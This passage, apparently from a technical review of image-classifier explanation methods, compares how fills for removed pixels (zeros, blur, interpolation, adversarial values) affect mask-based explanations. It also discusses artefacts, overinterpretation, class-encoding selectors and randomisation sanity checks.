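Their radio experiment shows that two fills can answer different questions about the same prediction. A network estimates signal strength across a city from the positions of transmitters, some measurements, and a map with a few buildings missing. In one case, it predicted a radio shadow where a building was missing from the map. Heiß and colleagues looked for the measurements and buildings responsible, using two ways to fill in the unselected measurements:

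- When they set them to zero, adding measurements mostly made the predicted map brighter. The search therefore identified the measurements that explain the bright areas.
- When they filled them in with a second network's estimates, the signal came out too strong, because fewer buildings blocked it. The search then identified the measurements that explain the dark areas, and it selected ones taken in the shadow of the missing building.

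Sufficiency masks are particularly hard for an inpainting model because they keep so little of the image. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) examines this with photographs of birds and the inpainting model DeepFill-v1. The model produced realistic background when it filled in the area of the bird, but the images looked unrealistic when it had to draw a background around a bird, which it had not been trained to do. Inpainting that is meant to keep images realistic can therefore fail when the mask is small.

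### How ROAR and ROAD replace pixels

Researchers have also tried to reduce the fill's effect when testing finished explanations. ROAR (remove and retrain), by Hooker and colleagues, replaces the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest with a fixed value, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures that network's accuracy. Because the new network is trained on images containing the fixed value, a loss of accuracy should come from the missing information rather than from an unfamiliar fill.

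However, the new network may use different evidence from the original. For example, a classifier might recognise polar bears only by the snow. A correct explanation would rank the snow highest, so ROAR would remove the snow from all the photographs. The new network could then learn to recognise the bear, so its accuracy would stay high and the correct explanation would score poorly. ROAR shows which pixels contain information about the class that is not available elsewhere, whether or not the original classifier used those pixels.

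ROAD, which Rong and colleagues published in 2022, needs no retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which is called noisy linear imputation. In the version described by Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) in *AIM*, the four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours are 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new pixel is 0.5 before the noise is added. When some neighbours are also missing, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

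Filling in removed pixels from their surroundings produces smooth transitions instead of grey holes, but it can also leave evidence of what was removed. The new pixels carry nearby colours, and the outline of a smooth patch can reveal the shape of the removed object. The added noise is meant to hide these traces.

### AIM replaces pixels with adversarial values

Hsieh and colleagues call their own test adversarial information masking (AIM). It first creates an adversarial version of the input, altered to make the classifier fail. To do this, it makes a small random change to the input, then takes ten steps that each shift the features in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The result must stay within a set distance of the original. Hsieh and colleagues choose this distance so that accuracy falls to about chance when every feature takes its adversarial value.

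The test then copies the adversarial values into only some of the features. One run starts with the features the explanation ranks highest, and another with the lowest. If the ranking is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The score is the average gap between the two accuracies, divided by the loss of accuracy when all features are replaced. For example, if accuracy is 0.9 on the original inputs and 0.1 on the fully adversarial ones, and the two runs are at 0.8 and 0.3 at some step, that step contributes 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

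A random ranking should score 0, because it contains no information about which features matter. Hsieh and colleagues used this expected score to check the fills. They compared AIM with zeros and with ROAD-based interpolation on images, sound and EEG recordings of brain activity.

For images, the random ranking scored 0.000 with AIM, −0.001 with zeros and 0.022 with interpolation, so AIM had no real advantage over zeros on this check. Its advantage was clearer for EEG features defined as time windows, where the random ranking scored 0.003 with AIM and 0.126 with zeros.

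Another set of results shows how much filling with zeros lowers accuracy by itself. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on images when the test replaces the highest-ranked features first, as a share of the loss from replacing all features. Grad-CAM marks broad regions using a late layer of the network.

| Ranking | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.724 | 0.800 | 0.762 |
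| Integrated gradients | 0.672 | 0.702 | 0.843 |
| Random | 0.527 | 0.535 | 0.763 |

When removed pixels were set to zero, removing random features lowered accuracy as much as removing the features Grad-CAM ranked highest. Scattered zeros probably disrupt a classifier even where they hide little of the object. Integrated gradients did better than Grad-CAM with zeros but worse with the other two fills.

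Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the two runs rank the explanation methods in the same order. AIM gave the most consistent order in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and feature type. On images, AIM was ahead in five cases and interpolation in four. Interpolation was ahead for all three networks on ImageNet, with correlations between the two orders of 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for AIM. When removed pixels were set to zero, the correlations on ImageNet were negative, so methods that did well in one run tended to do badly in the other. As Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge, consistency does not prove that a fill is unbiased. Interpolation may be consistent partly because of the information it leaves in the image.

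AIM also measures something close to sensitivity rather than sufficiency. Its adversarial values mislead the classifier instead of hiding what was in a pixel, so the test shows where the classifier is easily misled. The runs also replace at most about half of the features, while a small mask is meant to show that the classifier can do without 90 percent or more. Hsieh and colleagues tested gradient and Grad-CAM-type methods on convolutional networks for images, but did not test optimised masks or transformers. They recommend further tests in which researchers know which features are relevant.

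### SEAMS combines three kinds of content

Trędowicz and colleagues use a mixed fill during the search itself. Their method, SEAMS, optimises a mask with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, instead of Frank-Wolfe. It has no fixed size limit, but a budget, α, controls the average mask value, and the search adjusts α together with the mask. The objective adds the squared change in the output to 2α, so a larger budget helps only if it reduces the squared change by more than it increases 2α.

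The masked image combines the original x, a distractor and a blurred copy:

M⊙x + M″⊙x_dist + N⊙x_blur

Each pixel is a mix of the original image, a distractor and a blur. The original's share is the mask value M, the distractor's share M″ is the smaller of 1 − M and α, and the blur's share N is whatever remains. With α = 0.1, a pixel with mask value 0 is 10 percent distractor and 90 percent blur, and a pixel with mask value 0.95 is 95 percent original and 5 percent distractor.

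The distractor is a heavily distorted version of the same photograph, which SEAMS rotates, stretches, swirls, recolours and partly covers with grey rectangles. The distractor discourages masks that rely on colours and textures still visible in the blur, while the blur preserves the overall layout of the scene. Each step uses four new distractors and blurs. SEAMS also randomly crops, rotates and recolours the combined image before passing it to the classifier, so the mask has to work under moderate changes.

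The distractor contributes little by the end of the search. When Trędowicz and colleagues preserved the class probability of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the final budget averaged 0.015 over ten images. At that budget, a fully removed pixel is 98.5 percent blur, so the mask is sufficient mainly when combined with a blurred copy of the same photograph.

Trędowicz and colleagues measured how much this matters by replacing the blur with plain grey after the search. On ten images and a smaller transformer, the average class probability was 0.934 with blur and 0.682 with grey. The drop varied greatly between images:

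| Image | Blur | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Carousel | 0.968 | 0.967 |
| Spaniel | 0.932 | 0.341 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 1.000 | 0.261 |

They consider the grey results conservative, since the search never used that fill, and treat the difference as a measure of how much the mask relies on the blurred background. On this reading, the mask for the coucal does not contain enough evidence by itself. Testing the blurred photograph with no pixels kept would show how much of the evidence was in the background alone.

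### SEAMS scores with grey and interpolated fills

The main benchmark compares finished rankings using two fills that SEAMS did not use in its search. The deletion test removes pixels from least to most relevant, replaces them with the average colour and records the class probability until 90 percent are gone. Because the most relevant pixels go last, a larger area under the curve is better. The ROAD test keeps the top-ranked 10 or 20 percent and interpolates the rest. These are the results on ViT-B/16:

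| Method | Deletion, area under curve | ROAD, 10% kept | ROAD, 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 74.2% | 80.2% |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 56.4% | 70.7% |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 42.8% | 67.5% |
| Extremal perturbations | 55.7 | 23.7% | 47.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 51.0% | 75.3% |

DAVE is a gradient-based method for vision transformers, and iGOS++ optimises masks. SEAMS also came first on all three measures with a second transformer, DeiT-III-B/16. With 10 percent of pixels kept, its ROAD score on that model was 76.3 percent, against 58.9 percent for DAVE.

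These results are stronger evidence for SEAMS than a test with its own blur would be, because SEAMS kept its advantage with fills that its search had not used. But that advantage depended on keeping few pixels. When Trędowicz and colleagues averaged the ROAD scores from 10 to 90 percent, integrated gradients scored 83.1 on ViT-B/16 and SEAMS 80.2. They attribute this to saturation, since most methods recover the original prediction once enough pixels remain.

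SEAMS also did less well when ROAD removed the most relevant pixels first, a test in which lower scores are better. It scored 39.7 on ViT-B/16, behind iGOS++ at 27.4 and two other methods at 23.2. This fits its objective, which is to find enough evidence rather than all of it. In the basket of strawberries, removing the one berry in the mask would leave the others visible.

Trędowicz and colleagues used two simple controls to show that ROAD also has a bias. Both kept 10 percent of the pixels in each of 100 images, one as random pixels scattered over the image and the other as a square in the centre. The second network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, is convolutional.

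| Pixels kept | ViT-S/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 58.8% | 67.7% |
| Random, scattered | 51.6% | 43.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.3% | 47.1% |
| Central square | 13.5% | 17.4% |

Random pixels came close to SEAMS on the transformer and far outperformed integrated gradients. They are chosen without regard to what the classifier used, but interpolation can rebuild a rough version of the whole photograph from evenly scattered pixels, which it can't do from one compact region. Extremal perturbations produce smooth, connected masks, so part of their low ROAD score may come from the masks' shape rather than a poor choice of evidence.

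Trędowicz and colleagues also tested the masks on a network they had not used in the search. Masks optimised for ViT-S/16 preserved 53.6 percent of the class probability on ConvNeXt-Tiny, compared with 58.8 percent on ViT-S/16 itself, so the masks do more than exploit quirks of one network. But this transfer also means that part of a mask's score reflects evidence that many classifiers could use, whether or not the network being explained relied on it.

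### Longer searches produced lower ROAD scores

The published benchmark used 500 steps per search, which Trędowicz and colleagues chose to match the computation of the other optimised masks. On the first 100 images, they also tried shorter searches:

| Steps | Seconds per image | Deletion, area under curve | ROAD, 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9 | 64.9 | 79.6% |
| 100 | 9.9 | 66.5 | 79.7% |
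| 200 | 20.0 | 68.5 | 79.6% |
| 500 | 49.4 | 68.3 | 73.1% |

The ROAD score stayed level up to 200 steps and then fell by more than six points. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels. ROAD always keeps 10 percent of the pixels, so if the mask marks only 2 percent, four fifths of the kept pixels come from outside it. The order of those pixels is nearly arbitrary, as it is under SSplain's tight size limits.

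Another possibility is that the longer search adapted the mask too closely to the blurred fill, making it less suitable for interpolation. The deletion results are some evidence against this, because they also rely on a fill that the search did not use, yet they improved up to 200 steps and then barely changed. A more direct check would keep only as many pixels as each mask marks. If the longer searches then did at least as well, the explanation by Trędowicz and colleagues would be correct.

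Under either explanation, more optimisation did not improve the result on a test with a different fill and a fixed number of pixels. A comparison of solvers by distortion alone, such as the one between Frank-Wolfe and projected gradient descent, is not enough to predict such results.

### What agreement between fills can establish

If a mask preserves the output under several fills, its success does not depend on the peculiarities of one of them. The carousel mask preserved the output with both blur and grey, but the coucal mask did not. The evidence that the kept pixels are enough is therefore much stronger for the carousel.

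Agreement between fills is most informative when they have different weaknesses. Blur and interpolation both carry colours from the original into the removed area, so a mask could pass with both because of the same leftover evidence. Noise and inpainting have nearly opposite weaknesses, since noise is added without regard to the rest of the image, while inpainting may restore what the mask removed. In the ship example they disagree, which would alert a researcher to the role of the water.

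Macdonald and colleagues evaluated Frank-Wolfe masks with random fills, and neither the AIM nor the SEAMS experiments include these masks. The published results therefore do not show whether the masks' advantage over heatmaps would survive a change of fill. It might, as the advantage of SEAMS did with 10 percent of pixels kept.

Even if all possible fills gave the same result, that would not show which evidence the classifier used. In the four-feature example, the two masks that each keep a complete pair both have zero distortion with every fill from 0 to 1, because one complete pair already gives the highest possible score.

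## Masks that preserve the decision without showing its reasons

A mask can preserve a classifier's output under several fills and still mislead a reader about what the classifier used. The output may depend on edges that the mask creates, or on scattered pixels that mean nothing to people. When a second network chooses the pixels, its choice can also reveal the class, regardless of what those pixels contain.

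### Edges that the mask creates

A mask can create an edge where kept pixels meet replaced ones, even if the original image has no edge there. The outline of the cat in the completely black photograph was one example. Researchers call these patterns artefacts.

Fong and Vedaldi found artefacts in masks from their deletion game, in which a mask is optimised to lower the class score while removing as little of the image as possible. In a photograph with a cup, the mask lowered the score with intricate swirls along the rim. In another photograph, where the removed regions were filled with a constant colour, the mask left a pole in place and created sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky.

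Fong and Vedaldi noticed that noise and constant colours produce artefacts more easily than blur, because they create sharp contrasts. This is a concern for Frank-Wolfe masks, which use noise. Averaging the distortion over many random fills only partly prevents these artefacts, because the boundary between the noise and the kept pixels stays in the same place in every fill. *SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) used Frank-Wolfe to find a few hundred pixel values that make a classifier fail when altered, so a good solver does not by itself make meaningful features more likely.

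### Smoother masks

Fong and Vedaldi's remedies make fine patterns less likely to form in a mask. They optimise a mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarge it eightfold on each side, so 784 numbers control about 50,000 pixels. They also penalise differences between neighbouring values to discourage irregular shapes. During the search, they shift the mask at random by up to three pixels, so a pattern that works in only one position loses its effect.

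To test the masks, they blurred them further, converted them to zeros and ones, and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images. The class score fell quickly whether the masks applied noise, blur or a constant colour, although the search had used only blur. This is good evidence that the masks covered relevant regions, because the extra blurring and the conversion to zeros and ones remove most of the fine structure that artefacts depend on.

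Part of the fall could still come from damage that any mask would cause. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) estimates this part with uninformative masks. It takes the mask of a different, randomly chosen image, shifts it by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction, and uses its effect as an upper limit on the strength of the artefacts. This assumes that artefacts are not specific to one image, but the adversarial patterns that an optimiser finds are. The control may therefore miss artefacts in an optimised mask, since swirls fitted to the rim of one cup would probably do little in another photograph.

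Fong and colleagues later built smoothness into the mask. Ordinary smoothing averages neighbouring values, which turns (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) into something like (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), so no pixel is fully kept. Their version spreads each value to its neighbours at reduced strength and gives every pixel the largest value that reaches it. The result is (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), which changes gradually but still fully keeps one pixel.

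Smooth masks are less precise because they include whatever surrounds the relevant detail. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, a smooth mask can't keep the strings without the child's hands.

### CartoonX and masks on wavelet coefficients

In *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) kept the distortion objective but applied the mask to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a sum of patterns with different sizes and positions, and each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern.

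The simplest kind of wavelet describes a row of four pixels by its average and three differences. The row (8, 8, 2, 2) has an average of 5, and its halves lie 3 above and 3 below that average. The pixels within each half are equal, so the coefficients are 5, 3, 0 and 0. A uniform row (5, 5, 5, 5) has the coefficients 5, 0, 0 and 0. A pixel mask that keeps only the first pixel of the uniform row, with a fill of 0, gives (5, 0, 0, 0) and so creates an edge. A wavelet mask with the same fill can't create an edge in this row, because it multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, which leaves the three differences at 0.

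The CartoonX method minimises distortion plus a penalty on mask size. It uses Adam instead of Frank-Wolfe, and replaces each removed coefficient with noise that has the mean and spread typical of coefficients for patterns of the same size. A few coarse coefficients can describe a large smooth area, but fine details need many, so the resulting image looks like a simplified drawing with detail only where the classifier seems to need it.

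On 100 ImageNet photographs, CartoonX had lower distortion than pixel-based methods, including the penalised rate-distortion masks of 2019, when few coefficients remained. However, numbers of coefficients and pixels are not directly comparable, because one coarse coefficient can set the brightness of a large area. Kolek and colleagues reply that a random order of coefficients is no more efficient than a random order of pixels. That comparison does not rule out an advantage from coarse coefficients, because about three quarters of all wavelet coefficients describe the finest details, and a random order mostly picks those.

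Such images can be hard to interpret. In one example from Kolek and colleagues, a classifier labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog "diaper", and the CartoonX image looked like a man holding a baby. They suggest that the network associated diapers with babies, and babies with the way the man held the dog. But the search may also have removed details of the dog until the rest resembled a baby, even if the network had not responded to a baby in the original.

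### ShearletX and invented edges

*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues) replaces wavelets with shearlets, long, narrow patterns at many angles that describe edges more efficiently. Its method, ShearletX, looks for a mask that keeps the average class probability high. It also penalises the size of the mask and the total brightness of the masked image, which removes the blurry areas that CartoonX tends to leave.

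A shearlet mask provably cannot create new edges in a continuous image, one with unlimited resolution. Where the image is smooth, its shearlet coefficients shrink very quickly as the patterns get finer, while at an edge they shrink slowly. The mask multiplies each coefficient by at most 1, so it can't make the coefficients in a smooth region shrink as slowly as they would at an edge.

Digital images have a finest scale, so the proof covers them only approximately. With the simple wavelets from the four-pixel example, the row (8, 8, 8, 2) has an average of 6.5, a difference of 1.5 for the halves, and differences of 0 and 3 within them. Removing the last coefficient gives (8, 8, 5, 5), which has an edge between the second and third pixels, where the original had none.

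Kolek and colleagues therefore also measured the edges that masking adds. Their hallucination score is the number of edge pixels in the masked image that were not edge pixels in the original, divided by the number of edge pixels in the original. If the original has 1,000 edge pixels and the masked image adds 20 new ones, the score is 0.02. Their second score is the share of class probability that the mask retains, divided by the share of the image's information that it retains. A mask that retains 90 percent of the probability with 10 percent of the information scores 9.

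They computed both scores on 500 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet18 as the classifier. The smooth masks of Fong and colleagues created almost no artificial edges. ShearletX created somewhat more, but it retained more probability relative to the amount of information it kept. Pixel masks without a smoothness constraint created by far the most artificial edges, which in one case formed the shape of a barn that was not in the photograph.

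When Kolek and colleagues measured information by entropy, the masks with the most invented edges also had the best ratio of probability to information. The researchers ruled these masks out because of their hallucination scores, but a benchmark based only on preservation and size could have ranked them first. The experiment did not include Frank-Wolfe masks, but those are also pixel masks with a noise fill and no smoothness constraint, so they carry the same risk.

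A high hallucination score does not prove that the classifier responded to the new edges. An artefact can also occur with a low score, because the score measures only edges that the mask adds. For example, removing the bottom stroke of an E leaves an F and adds almost no edges. The baby in the CartoonX example could have appeared in the same way.

The supplement to *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) reports an insertion test on 50 photographs. The class probability rose faster than with the competing heatmaps as the highest-ranked shearlet coefficients were restored, but it collapsed when the unselected coefficients were then added in arbitrary order. Restoring more of the photograph therefore lowered the probability, at least until enough of it was back. A masked image may score highly partly because of what the mask removed.

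ShearletX is also slow, at about 54 seconds per image compared with 12 for the smooth masks.

### Limiting the mask to one contour

*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) restricts the mask much further, to a single region with a smooth outline. In the main experiments, 13 numbers describe the region, which is too few to draw fine swirls. Two give its centre, one gives its basic radius, and ten determine how the radius varies with direction.

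The search compares the network's summary of the image, a long list of numbers called an embedding, before and after masking. The embedding should stay similar when only the selected region remains and change when the search blurs that region. A third term in the objective keeps the region small.

The permitted shape also limits which explanations the search can find. Every straight line from the centre to a point in the region must stay inside it, so the region can't have a hole. If a classifier recognises polar bears by the snow around them, one contour could mark a patch of snow to one side, but it couldn't mark all the snow without including the bear. A neat outline around an object may therefore reflect the limits on the shape as much as the classifier's reasons. Karimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles holes, deep indentations and elongated objects poorly.

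The experiments show good agreement with human annotations. For DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, 81 percent of the explanation's weight fell on the annotated objects in 100 ImageNet images, compared with 76 percent for the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues. This agreement doesn't show that the classifier relied on those objects.

Another of their measures removes highly ranked regions and checks whether the prediction falls accordingly. For the classifier ResNet-50, the contours scored 0.050 and the smooth masks 0.091. The 95 percent confidence interval for the contours ran from −0.022 to 0.122, so the true value could be zero. For DINO, the contours scored 0.045 in the main results but −0.033 in the appendix, again with an interval that includes zero. Karimzadeh and colleagues show that the contours are compact and usually lie on the object, but not that they are more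 faithful.

### Confident decisions from 5 percent of the pixels

Even without invented edges, a sufficient mask may contain nothing that a person recognises. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the sufficient input subsets method to CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They looked for small sets of pixels on which a classifier stayed at least 99 percent confident when they replaced all the other pixels with the average colour.

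These sets contained less than 5 percent of the pixels on average, or about 50 of 1,024. When Carter and colleagues kept exactly 5 percent, their classifiers were as accurate as on complete images and 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more confident, depending on the network. Yet the kept pixels looked like scattered dots, and Carter and colleagues report that people could not make out meaningful features in them.

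They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that show nothing meaningful. Overfitting, where a network learns peculiarities of its training images, lowers accuracy on new images, but overinterpretation doesn't necessarily do so, because the patterns may also be in the test images. They give the example of a cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in the photographs when dermatologists already suspected cancer.

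### A bad explanation or a bad classifier

The scattered pixels could be a poor explanation of a sensible classifier. On the complete image, it may respond to the shape of a ship, while the search happens to find 50 pixels that also produce the score for "ship". The search has many opportunities to do so. It tests more than 500,000 altered images for one photograph. It also prefers removals that raise confidence, which helps to explain why confidence ended up higher than on the original. (The distortion objective would accept an equally strange set of pixels if it matched the original score.)

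The search can also add its own patterns. For the ResNet20 network, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom border. Carter and colleagues traced this to how the search broke ties between pixels, so the cluster is not evidence that the classifier relied more on that region.

On the other reading, the mask correctly shows that the classifier decides for bad reasons. Carter and colleagues favour this reading and support it by training new networks on images that contain only the selected pixels. With 5 percent of the pixels on CIFAR-10 and 10 percent on ImageNet, the new networks lost little accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. If the selected pixels were useful only because of quirks in the original network, a new one should not have been able to learn from them.

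They also tested how well one network's selected pixels worked on others without retraining:

| Network tested on the same 5 percent of pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The ResNet18 that selected them | 94.8% |
| A second ResNet18 | 25.8% |
| ResNet20 | 29.2% |
| VGG16 | 27.5% |

Guessing would give 10 percent. Carter and colleagues conclude that the dataset contains many different patterns and that each network may learn its own. The results are equally consistent with the search exploiting quirks of one network, since pixels chosen that way should also work badly on another. The SEAMS masks lost far less when moved to another network, although that experiment used different images and measured class probability. SEAMS masks also had to work after random cropping and recolouring, which probably excludes many fragile patterns.

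Two further findings give some support to each side. Misclassified images often had smaller sufficient sets, which suggests that the sets reflect something about how the classifier handles the complete image. Training with randomly missing pixels made the selected sets more meaningful to people. This training makes masked images more familiar to the network, so some of the original effect may have come from their unfamiliarity, but the training may also have taught the network to use better evidence.

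A more direct test would use complete images. A researcher could copy the selected pixels from a photograph of a ship into the same positions in a photograph of a truck. If the classifier relies on this pattern, its score for "ship" should rise more than it does when the same number of random pixels are copied. If it doesn't, the pattern probably works only when the rest of the image is missing. The test should include many truck photographs, because strong evidence for a truck could hide the effect in any one photograph.

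The retraining evidence also has a weakness. The search selected pixels to preserve the class that the original classifier predicted from the complete image. The positions of the kept pixels may therefore reveal that class to the new network, even if their colours do not.

### When the choice of pixels reveals the class

The position of a pixel can encode a label, just as the choice between sky and grass does in the Merlin-Arthur example. Suppose a masking network keeps only the left corner pixel of every cat photograph and the right corner pixel of every dog photograph. A second network, trained together with the first, learns that a visible left corner means "cat". Every mask has a rate of 1 and all the predictions are correct, but the colours of the kept pixels give no evidence about the animal.

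Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found this behaviour in L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together. The selector chooses which pixels to keep, and the predictor classifies the image from those pixels. On MNIST, L2X reached 96.0 percent accuracy from a single pixel per image. The selector had already classified the digit and encoded the class in the pixel's position, which was possible because an MNIST image has 784 positions and the code needs only ten.

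They also prove that the usual training objective rewards such codes. The best solution never keeps more than one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the objective penalises larger selections. A single position is enough to identify the class, so selecting more features only adds to the penalty. When the label is uncertain, combinations of positions can encode the class probabilities instead.

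These methods can also leave out a feature that decides which other features matter. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's death. The selector can use the blood test to choose between them and pass on only the scan or only the X-ray. This choice reveals the test result to the predictor, so the explanation omits the test even though it mattered for every patient.

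### Detecting a code with EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues propose checking selections with a separate network, EVAL-X. During training, each feature is kept or hidden by a separate coin flip. These random masks don't depend on the class, so EVAL-X can't learn a code from them. In the cat and dog example, photographs with only the left corner visible are equally often cats and dogs, so a well-trained EVAL-X gives each class a probability of 50 percent. The joint predictor's 100 percent accuracy therefore came from the code.

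ROAR does not protect against this problem, because its new network trains on the selected masks and can learn the code. Jethani and colleagues also train the predictor in their explanation method, REAL-X, on random masks, so encoding the prediction in the mask does not help the selector. They report that EVAL-X detected encoded predictions in experiments that included artificial data, MNIST and chest X-rays.

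Very small masks are difficult for EVAL-X. Its training masks keep or drop each of 784 pixels by a coin flip, and nearly all of them keep between 350 and 434 pixels. A mask that keeps one pixel is far outside that range, so EVAL-X has to extrapolate, although in theory perfect training would cover every possible mask.

A good EVAL-X score also does not identify what a particular classifier used. If EVAL-X learned to predict the outputs of the classifier that recognises ships by the water, it would still predict "ship" from the ship's pixels alone. EVAL-X can show when the kept pixels contain no information about the class, but it can't distinguish the feature the classifier uses from one that usually appears with it.

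### Masks optimised for one image

Like the relevance ordering test, the Frank-Wolfe search uses a fixed classifier, which can't learn a code. Jethani and colleagues trace the problem to a predictor that adapts to the selector. If an existing classifier ignores the corners of a photograph, a mask that keeps only the left corner of a cat picture and fills the rest with noise removes everything the classifier uses to recognise the cat. The distortion would be high, so the search would reject the mask.

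A fixed classifier also makes it harder to leave out a deciding feature. Suppose a classifier uses one group of features when a switch is positive and another when it is negative, and the fill is equally likely to be either. If a mask omits the switch, the classifier uses the wrong group half the time. This usually changes the score, so the search is more likely to keep the switch.

However, the search is given the output it has to reproduce and can choose positions very freely. Choosing 2,000 of the 150,528 features in an STL-10 photograph can convey about 15,000 bits of information, while naming one of ten classes takes fewer than four. This information can affect the score only through the classifier's existing responses, such as those to edges and shapes. The cat-shaped mask on a completely black photograph works this way, since the class comes from the outline and not from the kept pixels.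 For a fixed classifier, a class code in the chosen positions is therefore an artefact, and smoother masks leave less room for it.

The code can also matter after the search, when someone trains a new network on the masked images, as Carter and colleagues did. One can check for a code by training a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. If that network can't predict the class, the positions probably contain no usable code, but success is ambiguous because a mask that correctly marks a cat and contains no code still has the outline of a cat.

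Another check is to run the search for a class that is not in the image. A researcher could take photographs without dogs and look for masks of the usual size that give "dog" as high a score as a typical dog photograph gets. If the search often succeeds, it can produce a high score from almost any image, so low distortion for the correct class is weak evidence that the mask shows the classifier's reasons. If the search nearly always fails, the pixels kept for the correct class probably contain real evidence for it, although the classifier may have relied on other evidence in the complete image.

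## Tests against randomised models, internal activations and planted features

The Frank-Wolfe search minimises distortion, so a low distortion mainly shows that the search succeeded. Some other tests use information that the search does not use. Researchers can compare a mask with the mask for a network that has learned nothing, or record how masking changes the network's internal activations. They can also train a network so that they know in advance which features it must use.

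### The logic of randomisation tests

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned parameters. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this requirement into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they randomised a trained network's parameters layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after each step. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. This network can only guess on new images, so a heatmap that looks the same for both networks can't explain how the original connects images with labels.

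An edge detector would fail both tests because it traces the outlines in a photograph without using a classifier. Even so, the outline of a bird looks like a reasonable explanation for the answer "bird". Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backprop behaves much like an edge detector, because its heatmaps hardly changed however many layers they randomised, whereas those of simple gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backprop is also one of the seven methods that the Frank-Wolfe masks beat on the relevance ordering test, so that win was over a method whose heatmaps depend very little on what the network learned.

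The signs of the integrated gradients and Input×Gradient scores changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the shape of the bird remained visible for much longer. Both methods multiply pixel values by gradients. On a handwritten digit with a black background, every background pixel is 0, so its product with any gradient is also 0. The digit therefore stands out even if the gradient is random.

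A mask search contains a similar product. The derivative of the score with respect to a mask value is the gradient at that pixel multiplied by the difference between the original pixel and its fill. In a patch of clear sky, a blurred copy of the photograph is nearly identical to the original, so this derivative is close to zero for every network, trained or not. A search with a blurred fill therefore tends to favour edges and textures, whatever the network has learned. The Frank-Wolfe search uses noise as its fill, which rarely matches the original pixel, so this effect should be weaker.

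The outcome of a randomisation test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison on images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. One network learned to name the shape in the image, another learned to name the digit, and a third was random. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks, so the test did not favour either. A method may therefore fail a randomisation test partly because one object dominates the images, regardless of what the network does.

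### SEAMS masks for trained and randomised networks

Trędowicz and colleagues applied the parameter test to SEAMS, their mask search with a blurred fill. They randomised every parameter of a trained network, ran the whole search again on 100 ImageNet images, and compared the two masks for each image. They also repeated the search five times on the same network and, separately, compared the masks of two trained networks, the transformer ViT-S/16 and the convolutional ConvNeXt-Tiny.

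| Masks compared | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and randomised network | 0.278 | 0.042 |
| Repeat runs on ViT-S/16 | 0.841 | 0.617 |
| Repeat runs on ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.836 | 0.601 |
| ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.266 | 0.127 |

The last three rows are for searches that preserved the class probability. Searches that preserved internal representations instead gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 between repeat runs and about 0.30 to 0.33 between the two networks.

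The overlap is the number of pixels with a value above 0.5 in both masks, divided by the number with a value above 0.5 in at least one of them. If each mask had 1,000 such pixels, masks from two runs on ViT-S/16 would share about 760, masks from the two trained networks about 225, and masks from the trained and randomised networks about 80.

Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that SEAMS is not just a fixed edge detector, and the result supports this, because an edge detector would have produced the same map twice. But the correlation could also be low because the randomised network hardly responds to the image. With 1,000 classes, a random network may give each class a probability near 0.001 for any input. Almost every mask, including an empty one, then preserves the output, so the search can select pixels almost arbitrarily. The description of the test doesn't specify the network or the preserved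 output, so it is unclear whether this happened. Reporting how well an empty mask preserves the random network's output would show whether it did.

The random network's masks may have been less definite. Two masks made up only of zeros and ones, with an overlap of 0.042, can't have a correlation above about 0.20. The reported correlation is 0.278, so some of the agreement must come from partly kept pixels.

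Randomising the network one layer at a time, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would be more informative than randomising every layer at once. It would show whether a mask changes when only the last layers are randomised and the earlier layers still detect edges, fur and eyes.

### Why two trained networks agree so little

The masks of two trained networks correlate about as weakly as those of a trained and a random network, which seems odd because both trained networks recognise the same objects. The two correlations, 0.266 and 0.278, may be close partly by coincidence, since the two experiments may not have used the same images or preserved the same output.

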